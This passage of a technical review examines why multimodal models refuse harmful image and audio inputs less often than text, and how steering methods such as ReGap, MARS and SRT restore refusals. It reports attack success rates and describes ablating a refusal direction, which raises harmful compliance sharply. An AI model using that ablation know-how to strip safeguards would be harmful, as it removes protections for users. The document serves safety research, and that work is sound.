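| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 86.4 → 30.6 | 69.8 → 65.4 | 45.6 → 9.2 |
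| Qwen3-Omni | 83.8 → 48.5 | 58.1 → 36.3 | 26.4 → 16.9 |

On images, all three rates were lower than with the researchers' version of ShiftDC.

These rates count every answer that isn't a refusal, harmful or not. On Omni-SafetyBench, they also exclude inputs that the judge, GPT-5-mini, classifies as not understood by the model. Pan and colleagues counted only answers with harmful content, and their rates for Qwen3-Omni were far lower, at 21% for inputs with two modalities and 24% for inputs that combined text, audio and images or video. Their figures cover a different mix of formats, but the comparison shows how much the rates depend on which answers are counted.

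MiniCPM-o-4.5 barely improved on MM-SafetyBench, although its rate on Omni-SafetyBench images fell by 56 points. One possible reason is that the threshold misclassified most MM-SafetyBench inputs as harmless, so they received no correction. Guo and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Directly adding the refusal direction lowered the model's rate on MM-SafetyBench to 23.6%, so it was capable of refusing many of these requests.

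Performance on ordinary tasks changed little. OmniBench contains questions that require both an image and a sound, MMMU-Pro contains academic questions with images, and MMAU tests audio understanding. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | OmniBench | MMMU-Pro | MMAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 32.4 → 34.8 | 25.0 → 25.4 | 66.0 → 66.8 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 47.8 → 49.2 | 43.4 → 45.4 | 76.2 → 76.8 |
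| Qwen3-Omni | 48.8 → 49.6 | 50.0 → 50.6 | 77.6 → 76.8 |

With 500 questions in each test, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The good scores also do not show that removing drift is harmless in itself, because two of the models receive no correction on image inputs that the threshold classifies as harmless.

Guo and colleagues compared their drift correction method, ReGap, with adding the text refusal direction to every input. A test of the hypothesis needs to rule out this kind of general push towards refusal as the explanation. Adding the direction reduced attack success on images to 3.5% for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and 6.5% for MiniCPM-o-4.5, both lower than with ReGap. But it also reduced Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's score on OmniBench from 32.4 to 15.0. ReGap did better on usefulness, although the comparison was unequal because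 only ReGap adjusted its strength to the input. Adding the refusal direction only to inputs above the threshold might also have preserved ordinary performance.

### Whether drift causes the weaker refusals

The fixed-strength experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation between drift and attack success, because Guo and colleagues changed the hidden states while keeping the inputs the same. It shows that subtracting this vector can restore refusals. It is less certain whether the vector represents a general effect of modality, and whether that effect had weakened refusal in the first place.

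Guo and colleagues report no test with a random direction of the same size. This control would be useful because a model might decline more often after any large disturbance to its hidden states. Wei and colleagues did run it for JRS-Rem, and the random direction had almost no effect. A more demanding control would use a direction that is also at right angles to refusal but reflects a real difference between inputs, such as between two everyday topics. Guo and colleagues exclude inputs that the model did not understand, which removes some confused answers from the calculation, but they do not say how many inputs remained before and after the correction.

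A more serious problem is that all the pairs used to estimate drift are harmful requests. As with the shifts that Zou and colleagues measured, the average displacement may include both the effect of modality and a loss of the harm signal in pictures that the model misread. Removing the part along $r$ does not necessarily remove that loss, because $r$ separates harmful requests that were refused from harmful requests that were answered. Research on language models suggests that harmfulness and refusal have distinct directions. Subtracting the remaining drift could therefore add a harm signal that the model had failed to extract from the image, and later layers would then produce a refusal.

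Drift at right angles to one refusal direction may still affect refusal. Joad and colleagues found 11 distinct directions that all increased refusals when added to a model's states, and the drift vector could have a component along some of them. Estimating drift from harmless pairs would avoid much of this problem.

Guo and colleagues report only the effect of removing drift, and testing the effect of adding it would also help. If drift weakens refusal, adding it to a harmful text request should make the model more likely to answer, even though the request and its format stay the same.

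They also do not give text-only attack success rates for the test requests, so it's unclear whether the correction brings refusals back to the model's text-only level or pushes them beyond it.

### How independent the test data are

The main safety test uses requests that Guo and colleagues kept out of calibration, but these come from the same set of 972 as the calibration requests. Pan and colleagues converted all 972 with the same image generators, speech software and instruction templates. The results therefore show that the correction works for new requests in the same formats, but are weaker evidence that it works for pictures or phrasing from other sources.

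MM-SafetyBench is not fully separate either, since Pan and colleagues took 152 of their original requests from it. Guo and colleagues chose their calibration requests at random, so roughly half of the 152 probably ended up among them. Some may also appear in the 644 MM-SafetyBench examples used for testing. Despite this advantage, the correction hardly helped MiniCPM-o-4.5 on this benchmark.

AudioJailBench is a cleaner test of transfer because Pan and colleagues did not draw on it. All three models improved, with MiniCPM-o-4.5 falling from 45.6% to 9.2%. This supports the drift correction for speech but leaves the question about images open.

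### What remains on Qwen3-Omni

After correction, Qwen3-Omni still did not refuse 48.5% of the harmful image inputs that it understood. The threshold accounts for at most about 9 of those 48.5 percentage points, because it missed about 9% of harmful image inputs, which then received no correction.

Some of the remaining answers may not be harmful. Pan and colleagues found that Qwen3-Omni failed to refuse about 42% of the two-modality inputs it understood but gave harmful content for only 21%. A model that describes a picture of drugs or gives safety advice about it has not refused, but its answer may not need correcting.

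The correction could also be too weak. Guo and colleagues used a strength of 0.10 for images on this model and found that larger strengths eventually damage general ability. They also say that a single drift direction for images, audio and video may be too coarse, and that separate directions might work better.

But more accurate drift removal might not solve the problem. Adding the refusal direction left Qwen3-Omni not refusing 49.8% of the image inputs, almost the same as with ReGap (drift correction), even though it cut the model's MMMU-Pro score from 50.0 to 25.6. On the other two models, the same treatment nearly eliminated attack success on images. Guo and colleagues limited its strength to avoid broken output, so a stronger addition might have produced more refusals. For the inputs Qwen3-Omni still did not refuse, it may not have connected the picture with a harmful purpose, or its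 refusals of image inputs may depend on something that a direction learned from text does not capture.

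## Refusal directions learned from text in models of 2025 and 2026

Even with a text refusal direction added, Qwen3-Omni failed to refuse about half of the harmful image inputs it understood. Results from other recent models are more encouraging. If a direction computed from text alone can make a VLM refuse a harmful image, the refusal mechanism its backbone learned from text still works after multimodal training, and image inputs can still trigger it. Images may then often fail to trigger it because the hidden states are displaced, or because the model doesn't work out that the image makes the request harmful.

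### Applying a text direction to images

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* describes a simple test on Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B. For each model, the researchers computed a difference-in-means refusal direction from 100 harmful and 100 ordinary written instructions, using only the harmful ones it refused and the ordinary ones it answered. They then steered with this direction, scaled to length 1 and written $\hat{d}$, at one layer at a time:

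$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

Unlike adding a fixed vector, this moves a state further towards refusal if its projection is positive and further towards answering if its projection is negative.

The models had to caption images from ViSU, a set of 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images. When steered with $\alpha = 1$, they refused unsafe images more often than safe ones at the great majority of layers. The direction came only from text, so the text refusal mechanism must respond to something in the images. But steering also made the models refuse safe images, and Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of them when steered at layer 10. Larger values of $\alpha$ generally produced more refusals of both safe and unsafe images and lower scores on MMMU-Pro.

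Captioning an unsafe image isn't necessarily harmful, and developers may want their models to do it. The test is therefore better evidence that a direction learned from text can trigger refusals selectively than that images had weakened the models' refusals.

### Centring the hidden states

In Gemma 3, the states for safe and unsafe images both had large positive projections onto the refusal direction, so the steering formula caused over-refusal by pushing both towards refusal. The paper attributes the large projections to a dominant visual component that all images share.

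To estimate that component, the researchers ran $N$ randomly coloured images through the model and averaged the last-token states. They then subtracted the average from the state of each real image, which is called centring:

$$\mu_{\text{neu}}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{\text{neu},i}^{(l)}, \qquad h_c^{(l)} = h^{(l)} - \mu_{\text{neu}}^{(l)}$$

After centring, unsafe images projected towards refusal and safe ones towards answering. A separation score also rose in all three models. This score is the average cosine similarity with $\hat{d}$ for unsafe images minus the average for safe ones.

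The higher score does not mean that centring recovered lost information. If $\bar{h}_u$ and $\bar{h}_s$ are the average states for unsafe and safe images, the distance between them along the refusal direction stays the same:

$$(\bar{h}_u - \mu_{\text{neu}})\cdot\hat{d} - (\bar{h}_s - \mu_{\text{neu}})\cdot\hat{d} = (\bar{h}_u - \bar{h}_s)\cdot\hat{d}$$

Cosine similarity divides each projection by the length of the state, so the score can rise when centring removes a large shared vector and leaves shorter vectors. The difference between safe and unsafe images was present before centring. Centring moves the zero point of the projection, which affects steering because the formula depends on the projection's sign and size.

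It is also uncertain whether the shared component is visual. The average state for coloured images reflects the prompt and the chat template as well as the images. CMRM isolates the effect of a meaningless image by comparing it with a text-only input. Centring makes no such comparison, so much of $\mu_{\text{neu}}$ might appear in text-only inputs too.

### Which way images move the hidden state

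This finding seems to contradict Zou and colleagues, who found that images move harmful requests towards the harmless side. Both papers define their directions by contrasting harmful text with harmless text, so the definitions explain little of the conflict after adjusting for their opposite signs.

The baselines explain much more. Zou and colleagues measured how far a state moved from the state for the captioned version of the same request. The centring paper measured where image states lay relative to zero, without a matched text input.

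Both findings can be true at once. Suppose harmless text lies at 2 on the refusal axis and harmful text at 10, while harmless images lie at 4 and harmful images at 5. Every image then has a positive projection, which looks like a pull towards refusal, but moving the harmful content from text to an image still shifts the state 5 units towards the harmless side. Zero has no special meaning on this axis, because subtracting two averages gives a direction but not a threshold for refusal. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) found that in the late layers of Qwen3-VL-32B, harmful text aligned most strongly with the refusal direction and harmful images showed a moderate increase in alignment, which fits this account.

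Differences between models may also contribute to the disagreement. Zou and colleagues studied two much older models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, and asked them to answer requests rather than write captions. The centring paper includes a steering test on LLaVA-1.5-13B, but its analysis of projections covers only the newer models. Applying both measurements to the same model and requests would show how much of the disagreement remains.

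### Triggering refusal without removing the shift

The paper turns centring into a method called Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS). MARS uses the centred state to decide whether to steer, then changes the original state. Combining its equations gives

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + r\,\hat{d} & \text{if } (h - \mu_{\text{neu}})\cdot\hat{d} > 0 \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the distance from the centred state to the nearer of two text averages, one for refused and one for answered instructions. An image state further from both averages therefore gets a larger push towards refusal. MARS chooses its layer using text data and the average for coloured images, without any unsafe images.

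The table shows refusal rates on ViSU, in per cent, for safe and then unsafe images. It includes two more recent models, Molmo2 8B and Qwen3.5 9B.

| Model | No steering | MARS | MARS without centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 / 18.2 | 1.3 / 43.3 | 4.0 / 26.4 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 / 0.2 | 7.3 / 68.1 | 99.2 / 97.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 / 11.2 | 10.3 / 70.4 | 63.9 / 72.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.1 / 14.2 | 2.2 / 78.5 | 14.8 / 97.9 |
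| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 / 22.9 | 0.6 / 51.1 | 5.3 / 66.4 |

Centring prevented most of the unnecessary refusals, and using eight coloured images for it worked about as well as using 128. Centring also reduced refusals of unsafe images in Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro hardly changed in four of the models but dropped from 35.6% to 24.5% in Qwen3.5.

MARS leaves the image-induced shift in place, so its success shows that the text refusal mechanism can work despite the shift. It does not show that undoing the shift restores refusal. The paper compares MARS with other defences but not with a random direction, and its tests on safe images do not cover harmless requests that sound dangerous.

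In a test on HADES, the five models refused between 76.6% and 96.5% of inputs when the text stated the harmful request, even with a harmful image attached. They refused only 16.7% to 65.3% when the text was neutral and the harm was left to the image, which included written cues. Both versions used the same images, so the presence of image tokens cannot explain the difference.

MARS raised the refusal rate for the neutral version to between 88.3% and 99.5% in four models and to 59.2% in Gemma 3. These states must have carried some sign of harm from the image for MARS to steer them. The method was less reliable on harmful videos, where it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate from 28.8% to 88.2% but InternVL 3.5's only from 4.7% to 11.9%.

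### Risks the model sees but does not act on

Xiao and colleagues studied requests whose text is harmless alone but risky when combined with an image. In their pilot test, the model answered safely 98.3% of the time when the text contained the harmful cues, but only 53.3% when the image did.

They then read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37% of them, the model appeared to ignore the risky part of the picture. For example, it gave general advice on communicating under pressure when the image showed a woman pointing a gun at a man. In the other 63%, it responded to the risky content but missed what that content implied. For example, when a user asked about changing the parts of a "mechanical item", the model correctly identified the item as a firearm and then gave advice.

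The second pattern is hard to attribute to poor image recognition. But not every case calls for a refusal. In one, a user wants to invite a friend to play the piano with both hands, and the picture shows that the friend has a limb difference. A good answer would account for this and suggest a more considerate invitation.

To isolate the effect of wording, Xiao and colleagues paired each of 300 generated pictures from MM-SafetyBench with an explicitly harmful request and a harmless-sounding version of it. In both Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, in the middle of the layers most closely tied to refusal, the two versions lay close together on an axis for meaning but far apart on an axis for refusal. Because both versions used the same picture, the picture's distance from text cannot explain their separation on the refusal axis. The experiment did not test the explicit request without a picture,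 so it does not show whether the picture weakened refusal.

Attention may also be an explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker. Harmful words in explicit requests received 16.23% of the attention given to text tokens, while visual tokens with harmful meanings in failed requests with unsafe images received 2.98% of the attention given to image tokens. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because an image often produces hundreds of tokens. If attention were uniform, one harmful word among ten text tokens would receive 10%, and ten harmful image tokens among 500 would receive 2%. The percentages could therefore differ widely even if the model gave both kinds of cue more attention than chance.

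### Moving a signal from harmful text to risky images

To see whether the model could use its text refusals on these inputs, Xiao and colleagues added the vector described earlier, which runs from risky image-text requests it answered to harmful text requests it refused. They measured the effect of this vector, $v$, with a refusal score:

$$R(x; v) = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x; v)}{1 - p_{\text{ref}}(x; v)}$$

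The probability $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the total probability of first tokens that typically begin a refusal. At many layers the score rose for both harmless image questions and risky inputs, so the researchers chose the layer and token position with the largest difference between the two increases.

Their method, safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT), then trains the vector with the model's weights fixed. The training objective preserves the vector's effect on risky inputs and reduces its effect on harmless ones, both in later hidden states and in next-token probabilities.

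The table shows unsafe or attack success rates, in per cent, before and after SRT. SIUO contains text and images that are harmless separately but risky together. VLSBench puts the risk in the image. HoliSafe covers several combinations.

| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| SIUO | 46.7 → 19.8 | 68.9 → 23.4 |
| VLSBench | 34.1 → 1.5 | 69.4 → 3.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 43.1 → 23.1 | 68.7 → 20.1 |
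| HoliSafe, harmless text and unsafe image | 92.5 → 64.5 | 96.7 → 64.6 |
| HoliSafe, harmful text and safe image | 33.3 → 8.0 | 52.2 → 16.5 |

The HoliSafe rates come from matching refusal phrases, so a safe answer without such a phrase may count as a successful attack. This could explain some of the high rates that remain, but SRT still left many inputs without a refusal.

Xiao and colleagues used 300 VLSBench examples to build and train the vector, so the results on that benchmark also need some caution. When they used SIUO instead, the unsafe rates on VLSBench were still only 3.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 2.7% for Gemma-3-12B, so the overlap explains little of the improvement. MM-Vet has a similar problem because it supplied all the harmless training examples and also served as a test of usefulness. MME is a cleaner test because it was not used in training, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 2,390 on it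 before SRT and 2,389 after.

Most of the effect does not depend on training the vector. The untrained version lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe rate on SIUO from 46.7% to 25.1%. It had a larger effect on Gemma-3-12B, lowering the rate to 11.4%, but the model's MM-Vet score fell from 62.8 to 56.0. This suggests that part of the vector pushes Gemma towards refusal or otherwise disturbs its answers. SRT gave a better balance, and the share of Gemma's SIUO answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 33.7% to 61.0%.

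### A gap in geometry or a failure to infer the harm

These results show that the refusal mechanism works once the model has a strong enough signal of danger, but not that the distance between images and text had blocked that signal. Because $v$ also reflects the explicit harm in the text requests, adding it could supply a judgment of danger that the model had failed to reach by itself.

The answers after steering suggest that the model often had the visual information it needed. With SRT, Qwen3-VL-8B described the woman pointing a gun and explained why its advice could make the situation worse. The vector was the same for every input, so it could not have contained information about that particular picture. It may have made the model look for danger and connect what it found to the request, much as a written warning would.

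On this evidence, a failure to infer or act on the harm better explains many of these cases. Saha and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about images and captions that are harmful only together. A direct test, which Xiao and colleagues do not report, would replace each image with an accurate caption. If the model still missed the danger, the geometry of image inputs could not be the main reason. A large improvement would make a problem with images more likely.

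### Where a single direction still controls refusal

Strengthening a direction can show that it triggers refusal, but not that the model normally relies on it. In *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?*, Han, Choi and Takahashi (2026) tested for this reliance by removing a single difference-in-means direction at different places in multimodal models. They computed the direction from harmful and harmless text for the language backbone, and from harmful and harmless images or audio for the encoder, the projector and the layers that combine modalities.

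They gave Vision-Instruct, a VLM in the Llama family, explicit harmful requests paired with HADES images, and gave Qwen2-Audio spoken harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, before and after the removal.

| Model | Backbone | Outside the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-Instruct | 3.4 → 61.6 | 2.1 → 2.1 (projector and fusion layers) |
| Qwen2-Audio | 3 → 84 | 2 → 3 (projector) |

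Removing a random direction of the same length from Vision-Instruct's backbone left the rate at 2.4%. Refusal in these models therefore still depends on a direction that can be learned from text, even when the input includes an image or speech.

This direction also seems to predate the multimodal training. Han and colleagues took a refusal direction from the text-only Llama 3.1 8B and removed it from LLaVA-Mini, a VLM in the same family. Removing it had the same effect on refusals as removing LLaVA-Mini's own direction. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a backbone can keep its refusal mechanism after learning to process images, although it comes from one pair of models.

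The effect depended on whether the text was harmful. Harmful requests paired with harmless images gave a similar result, but harmful images paired with harmless text did not. The removal also had no effect on FigStep, where the image contains the harmful instructions. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how a VLM refuses explicit requests than of why it misses harm in pictures.

Han and colleagues also measured how far an image moved the state of Vision-Instruct along the text refusal direction. They divided the movement by the distance between harmful and harmless text:

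$$\rho = \frac{\Delta h \cdot \hat{v}_{\text{text}}}{g}$$

Here $\Delta h$ is the change in the hidden state and $g$ is the distance between the two text averages. The size of $\rho$ was between 0.07 and 0.11 for images, while removing the direction in the backbone gave 0.64. Images barely moved this model's hidden state along its refusal axis, which fits the model's low attack success rate on requests with images. There is therefore little weakening of refusals in this model for the modality gap to explain.

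### What the negative results leave open

The lack of an effect outside the backbone may mean that the encoder and projector contain no refusal direction, that the method missed one that exists, or that the backbone restores refusal after the change. The comparison is also uneven, because the backbone's directions came from text and the others came from images or audio.

Han and colleagues checked the method by comparing each direction with 50 random ones of the same length and measuring how strongly the model preferred refusing over complying. In the middle of the backbone, the text direction weakened that preference more than all 50 random directions did. The image directions in the projector and encoder ranked between 28 and 32, close to the 25.5 expected by chance. The backbone result did not hold at every layer and strength, because some random changes in early layers were equally disruptive.

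Even a strong result for one refusal direction would not rule out others. Joad and colleagues found several distinct refusal directions in language models. They treat adding and removing these directions as tests of whether the directions are relevant to refusal, not as proof that refusal works through any one of them. Han and colleagues make a similarly limited claim and leave searches for multiple directions to future work.

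The difference between locations was smaller on 200 unsafe inputs from VLGuard. Removing the direction in Vision-Instruct's backbone raised the attack success rate from 3% to 15%, while removing it in the projector raised the rate by 2 percentage points and in the encoder by 3.5. A stronger change in the encoder raised the rate to 23.2%, which suggests that the encoder can affect refusal, although 11.5% of the answers were gibberish.

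When Han and colleagues made random changes in the encoder of the same size as the change along the image direction, the rate rose to 32%, compared with 7.5% for the image direction. Disturbing image features arbitrarily may thus weaken refusal more than removing the features that distinguish harmful pictures. This is compatible with the idea that unfamiliar image vectors interfere with refusal, but random noise differs from the ordinary gap between images and text.

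The method also failed in some text models, including pruned models and ones that generate text by diffusion. On LLaVA-1.5, removing the text direction raised the attack success rate only from 27% to 44%, while removing a random direction raised it to 30%. Removing a single text direction affects refusal less in LLaVA-1.5 than in Vision-Instruct, perhaps because LLaVA-1.5 refuses less consistently to begin with.

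Han and colleagues tested the image-induced shift most directly, also using LLaVA-1.5. They computed a direction from the difference between the model's states with and without an image, then removed it from the backbone. The attack success rate on 104 requests with images fell from 38% to 24%. This supports the idea that the shift weakens refusal in that older model, as the CMRM results suggested. But reversing the sign of the direction did not increase harmful answers. An increase would be expected if movement along the direction were enough to weaken refusal.

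## Narrowing the gap while the projector is trained

CMRM, ShiftDC, JRS-Rem and ReGap (drift correction) all change hidden states while a trained model runs. They leave the image tokens as far from text tokens as before, so they can't show whether that distance weakens refusal. Yang and colleagues tested this by training models whose image tokens lie closer to text tokens. Their method, REGAP (pretraining), penalizes the distance while the projector is trained. It is unrelated to ReGap (drift correction), which is by Guo and colleagues.

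### Measuring the gap between image and text tokens

Yang and colleagues measured the gap with the Modality Integration Rate (MIR). Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024) introduced MIR in *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate* to judge the first stage of VLM training without running the second.

To calculate it, they run a set of images and texts through the model and collect the vectors of all image tokens and all text tokens at each layer. They scale both kinds by the same factor, so that the text tokens have an average length of 1, and drop tokens with extreme lengths. With $\mu$ for the mean of each set and $\Sigma$ for its covariance, the Fréchet distance at layer $k$ is

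$$F_k = \|\mu_{v,k} - \mu_{t,k}\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_{v,k} + \Sigma_{t,k} - 2(\Sigma_{v,k}\Sigma_{t,k})^{1/2}\big)$$

The first term compares the centres of the image and text tokens, and the second compares how they spread around those centres. MIR is the logarithm of the sum over all layers:

$$\text{MIR} = \log \sum_k F_k$$

A low MIR means that image tokens as a group resemble text tokens as a group, not that a picture of a bomb produces vectors close to the vector for the word "bomb". When Huang and colleagues replaced the captions of 100 images with unrelated news text, the MIR of LLaVA-1.5-7B stayed about the same.

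They also found that in most VLMs the gap is largest in the first layers and closes towards the middle ones. Several of the steering studies found the clearest signs of refusal in the middle layers, where image tokens already look more like text. So if the gap weakens refusal, it may do so through processing in earlier layers.

### What a correlation across five models is worth

Yang and colleagues compared MIR with the unsafe rate on HADES requests, each paired with a matching photograph from Google. Across models, the unsafe rate had a correlation of 0.71 with MIR measured after fine-tuning and 0.78 with MIR measured after pretraining, which is what they call the stage that trains the projector. The correlation between the two MIR values was 0.93.

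The paper says that the comparison covers five models but names four: LLaVA-1.5-7B, a version of it fine-tuned with LoRA (which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights), ShareGPT4V and MiniGPT-4. The appendix does list five, but with two 13-billion-parameter LLaVA models and without MiniGPT-4:

| Model | MIR after pretraining | MIR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 13B | 2.69 | 2.71 |
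| LLaVA 13B, LoRA | 2.69 | 2.80 |
| LLaVA 7B | 3.35 | 3.09 |
| LLaVA 7B, LoRA | 3.35 | 3.81 |
| ShareGPT4V | 2.48 | 2.53 |
| With REGAP (pretraining) | 2.27 | 1.85 |

Five models are very few for a correlation. The usual test statistic for a correlation $r$ among $n$ models is

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

For $r = 0.71$ and $n = 5$, the t-statistic is 1.75 and the p-value is about 0.18. If MIR and safety were unrelated, about 18% of samples of five models would still show a correlation at least this strong in either direction. For $r = 0.78$, the p-value is about 0.12.

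The five models aren't independent cases either. Four of them are versions of LLaVA, and each LoRA version shares its pretrained projector with the fully fine-tuned one. That leaves only three distinct values of MIR after pretraining. The models with low values also differ in other ways. Liu and colleagues found that the larger LLaVA gave fewer unsafe answers than the smaller one even without an image. Huang and colleagues found that MIR falls when developers use longer captions or train more of the backbone. They also found that models with a lower MIR tend to do better on ordinary benchmarks, so a low MIR may simply indicate a better-trained model.

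The correlation of 0.93 is harder to reproduce, since the values in the appendix give 0.86 for the five models, or 0.90 with the REGAP (pretraining) model included. These values also complicate the claim that the gap emerges in pretraining and persists. Both 7-billion-parameter LLaVA models start fine-tuning with an MIR of 3.35, but one ends at 3.09 and the other at 3.81. That difference is larger than the difference between the pretrained 7B and 13B models, so fine-tuning can change the gap as much as the choice of model does.

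### The REGAP (pretraining) loss

The experiment with a changed projector is better evidence than the correlations, because the data and architecture stay the same. Yang and colleagues could not easily use MIR itself as a penalty, since it requires the square root of a large matrix, which is slow and numerically unstable. They used the average squared distance between every image token $f^v_a$ and every text token $f^t_b$ of the same image-caption pair:

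$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\|f^v_a - f^t_b\|^2$$

They then added it to the usual caption loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$$

The distance term starts out much larger than the caption loss and would dominate training without scaling. Yang and colleagues therefore set $\alpha$ to the ratio $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}/\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$ during a warm-up period, which makes the two terms equal in size, and then kept $\alpha$ fixed. The penalty adds about 5% to the training time.

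They describe it as a fine-grained matching of the two modalities, but the formula does something simpler. With $\bar{f}^v$ and $\bar{f}^t$ for the average image and text tokens, it is equal to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \|\bar{f}^v - \bar{f}^t\|^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a}\|f^v_a - \bar{f}^v\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}\|f^t_b - \bar{f}^t\|^2$$

The first term pulls the average image token towards the average word embedding of the caption, and the second pulls the image tokens towards one another. The last term is constant because the word embeddings are frozen at this stage. The penalty alone would be lowest if all 576 image tokens were identical and so carried no detail about the picture, and only the caption loss prevents this.

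REGAP (pretraining) might therefore lower the unsafe rate by making image tokens more alike, so that the image influences the answer less. A penalty that reduces the spread of the image tokens without moving them towards text would be a useful control. It would also help to measure how the image shifts the last input token before and after the change, because Yang and colleagues' distances concern the image tokens themselves.

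Some of the distance between image and text tokens may matter little to begin with. In early layers, image tokens differ greatly from text tokens in vector length, as Huang and colleagues point out, and the normalisation inside each layer removes much of that difference. The rest persists because each layer adds its update to the original vector. A gap 30 times the distance between text tokens therefore does not necessarily have 30 times the effect on the backbone.

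### Why the penalty acts on the input layer

The projector's output goes straight into the backbone's input layer, so the penalty can directly control the distance there. Yang and colleagues found that bringing the tokens closer at the input also narrowed the gap in later layers, and that the gap stayed narrower after fine-tuning.

*Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) offers some support for narrowing the gap during projector training. It reports that this training mainly moves image features into a range the language model can use, and doesn't teach detailed links between pictures and words. A projector calculated from summary statistics of each modality, without training, performed nearly as well as one trained on 558,000 captioned images. Testing such a projector on harmful requests would show whether matching the distributions of image and text features is enough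 to preserve refusals.

Yang and colleagues also tried the penalty in other places. The table shows unsafe rates, in per cent, for HADES requests paired with either photographs or generated pictures that the benchmark's creators had refined to make them more harmful.

| Where the penalty acts | Photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 68.3 | 68.1 |
| Input layer, pretraining | 52.0 | 63.2 |
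| First three layers, pretraining | 63.2 | 70.6 |
| Last layer, pretraining | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| During fine-tuning | 67.0 | 65.2 |

With generated pictures, penalties on deeper layers left the model slightly less safe than training with no penalty. This seems to conflict with the idea that refusal recovers whenever image and text tokens move closer together. But those penalties may not have narrowed the gap, because the projector only indirectly controls the distance between tokens many layers later. Comparing the gap in each version would show whether they did.

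Using the penalty during fine-tuning sometimes made the model collapse and produce no useful output. Even at a strength of 0.01, it could make the model less safe. This may be because fine-tuning also changes the backbone, so the model can reduce the distance by distorting its representations of text as well as images.

Applying the penalty to a random sample of image tokens also worked less well than applying it to all 576. On average, a random sample gives the same penalty, so the weaker results may come from noisier training or ordinary variation between runs. Such variation would make the smaller differences in the table hard to trust.

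### How much of the increase the penalty removed

To judge the size of the effect, one can compare the drop in the unsafe rate with the increase that the images had caused. If $U$ is the unsafe rate, the share of the excess over text that a method closes is

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{U_{\text{before}} - U_{\text{after}}}{U_{\text{before}} - U_{\text{text}}}$$

The table gives this share for the LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The text-only column comes from Vicuna-7B, the model's language backbone.

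| Test | Text only | No penalty | REGAP (pretraining) | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, photographs ("Toxic") | 26.1 | 68.3 | 52.0 | 39% |
| HADES, adversarial images | 26.1 | 59.1 | 48.0 | 34% |
| HADES, generated pictures | 26.1 | 68.1 | 63.2 | 12% |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated pictures | 2.6 | 31.4 | 29.8 | 6% |
| MM-SafetyBench, typographic | 2.6 | 30.4 | 25.9 | 16% |
| MM-SafetyBench, combined | 2.6 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 0% |
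| FigStep | 0.5 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 0.3% |
| Average | 12.4 | 50.4 | 44.8 | 15% |

The 16.3-point drop on photographs is too large to be due to the benchmark's choice of requests, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points with 750 requests. But this is the best result in the table, and on average about 85% of the excess remained.

The share of the excess that the penalty removed is easiest to interpret for HADES, where the text states the harmful request. That share was 39%, less than one might expect. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a blank image accounted for about two thirds of the increase that harmful photographs caused in LLaVA-1.5. If the distance between image and text tokens explained all of the blank image's effect, removing that distance should close roughly two thirds of the excess on photographs. However, the penalty only narrowed the gap, and the two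 papers tested different versions of LLaVA.

Vicuna is also an imperfect baseline because it never went through LLaVA's training on images. Part of the excess could come from that training rather than from the images in the test. That part may be small, since Li and colleagues measured almost exactly the same text-only rate for LLaVA-1.5.

Other defences did about as well on average. SimCLIP and RobustCLIP, which retrain the image encoder to resist small malicious changes to a picture, brought the average to 44.2% and 43.9%, and CMRM brought it to 45.2%. Combining SimCLIP with REGAP (pretraining) brought it to 33.5%, better than either alone. Yang and colleagues claim that such combinations match the safety of text-only models on every benchmark, but 33.5% is nearly three times the text-only average.

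### Whether a smaller gap makes a model safer

If the gap were the main cause of the weaker refusals, models with smaller gaps should be safer, however the gap was narrowed. The published numbers do not fit this well. The REGAP (pretraining) model has an MIR of 1.85 after fine-tuning, below ShareGPT4V's 2.53, yet it gave unsafe answers to 52.0% of the HADES requests with photographs, compared with 47.2% for ShareGPT4V without any penalty. The two models differ in their training data, so something other than the gap may account for ShareGPT4V's advantage. That possibility would equally weaken the evidence from the original correlation, which also compares models with different training data.

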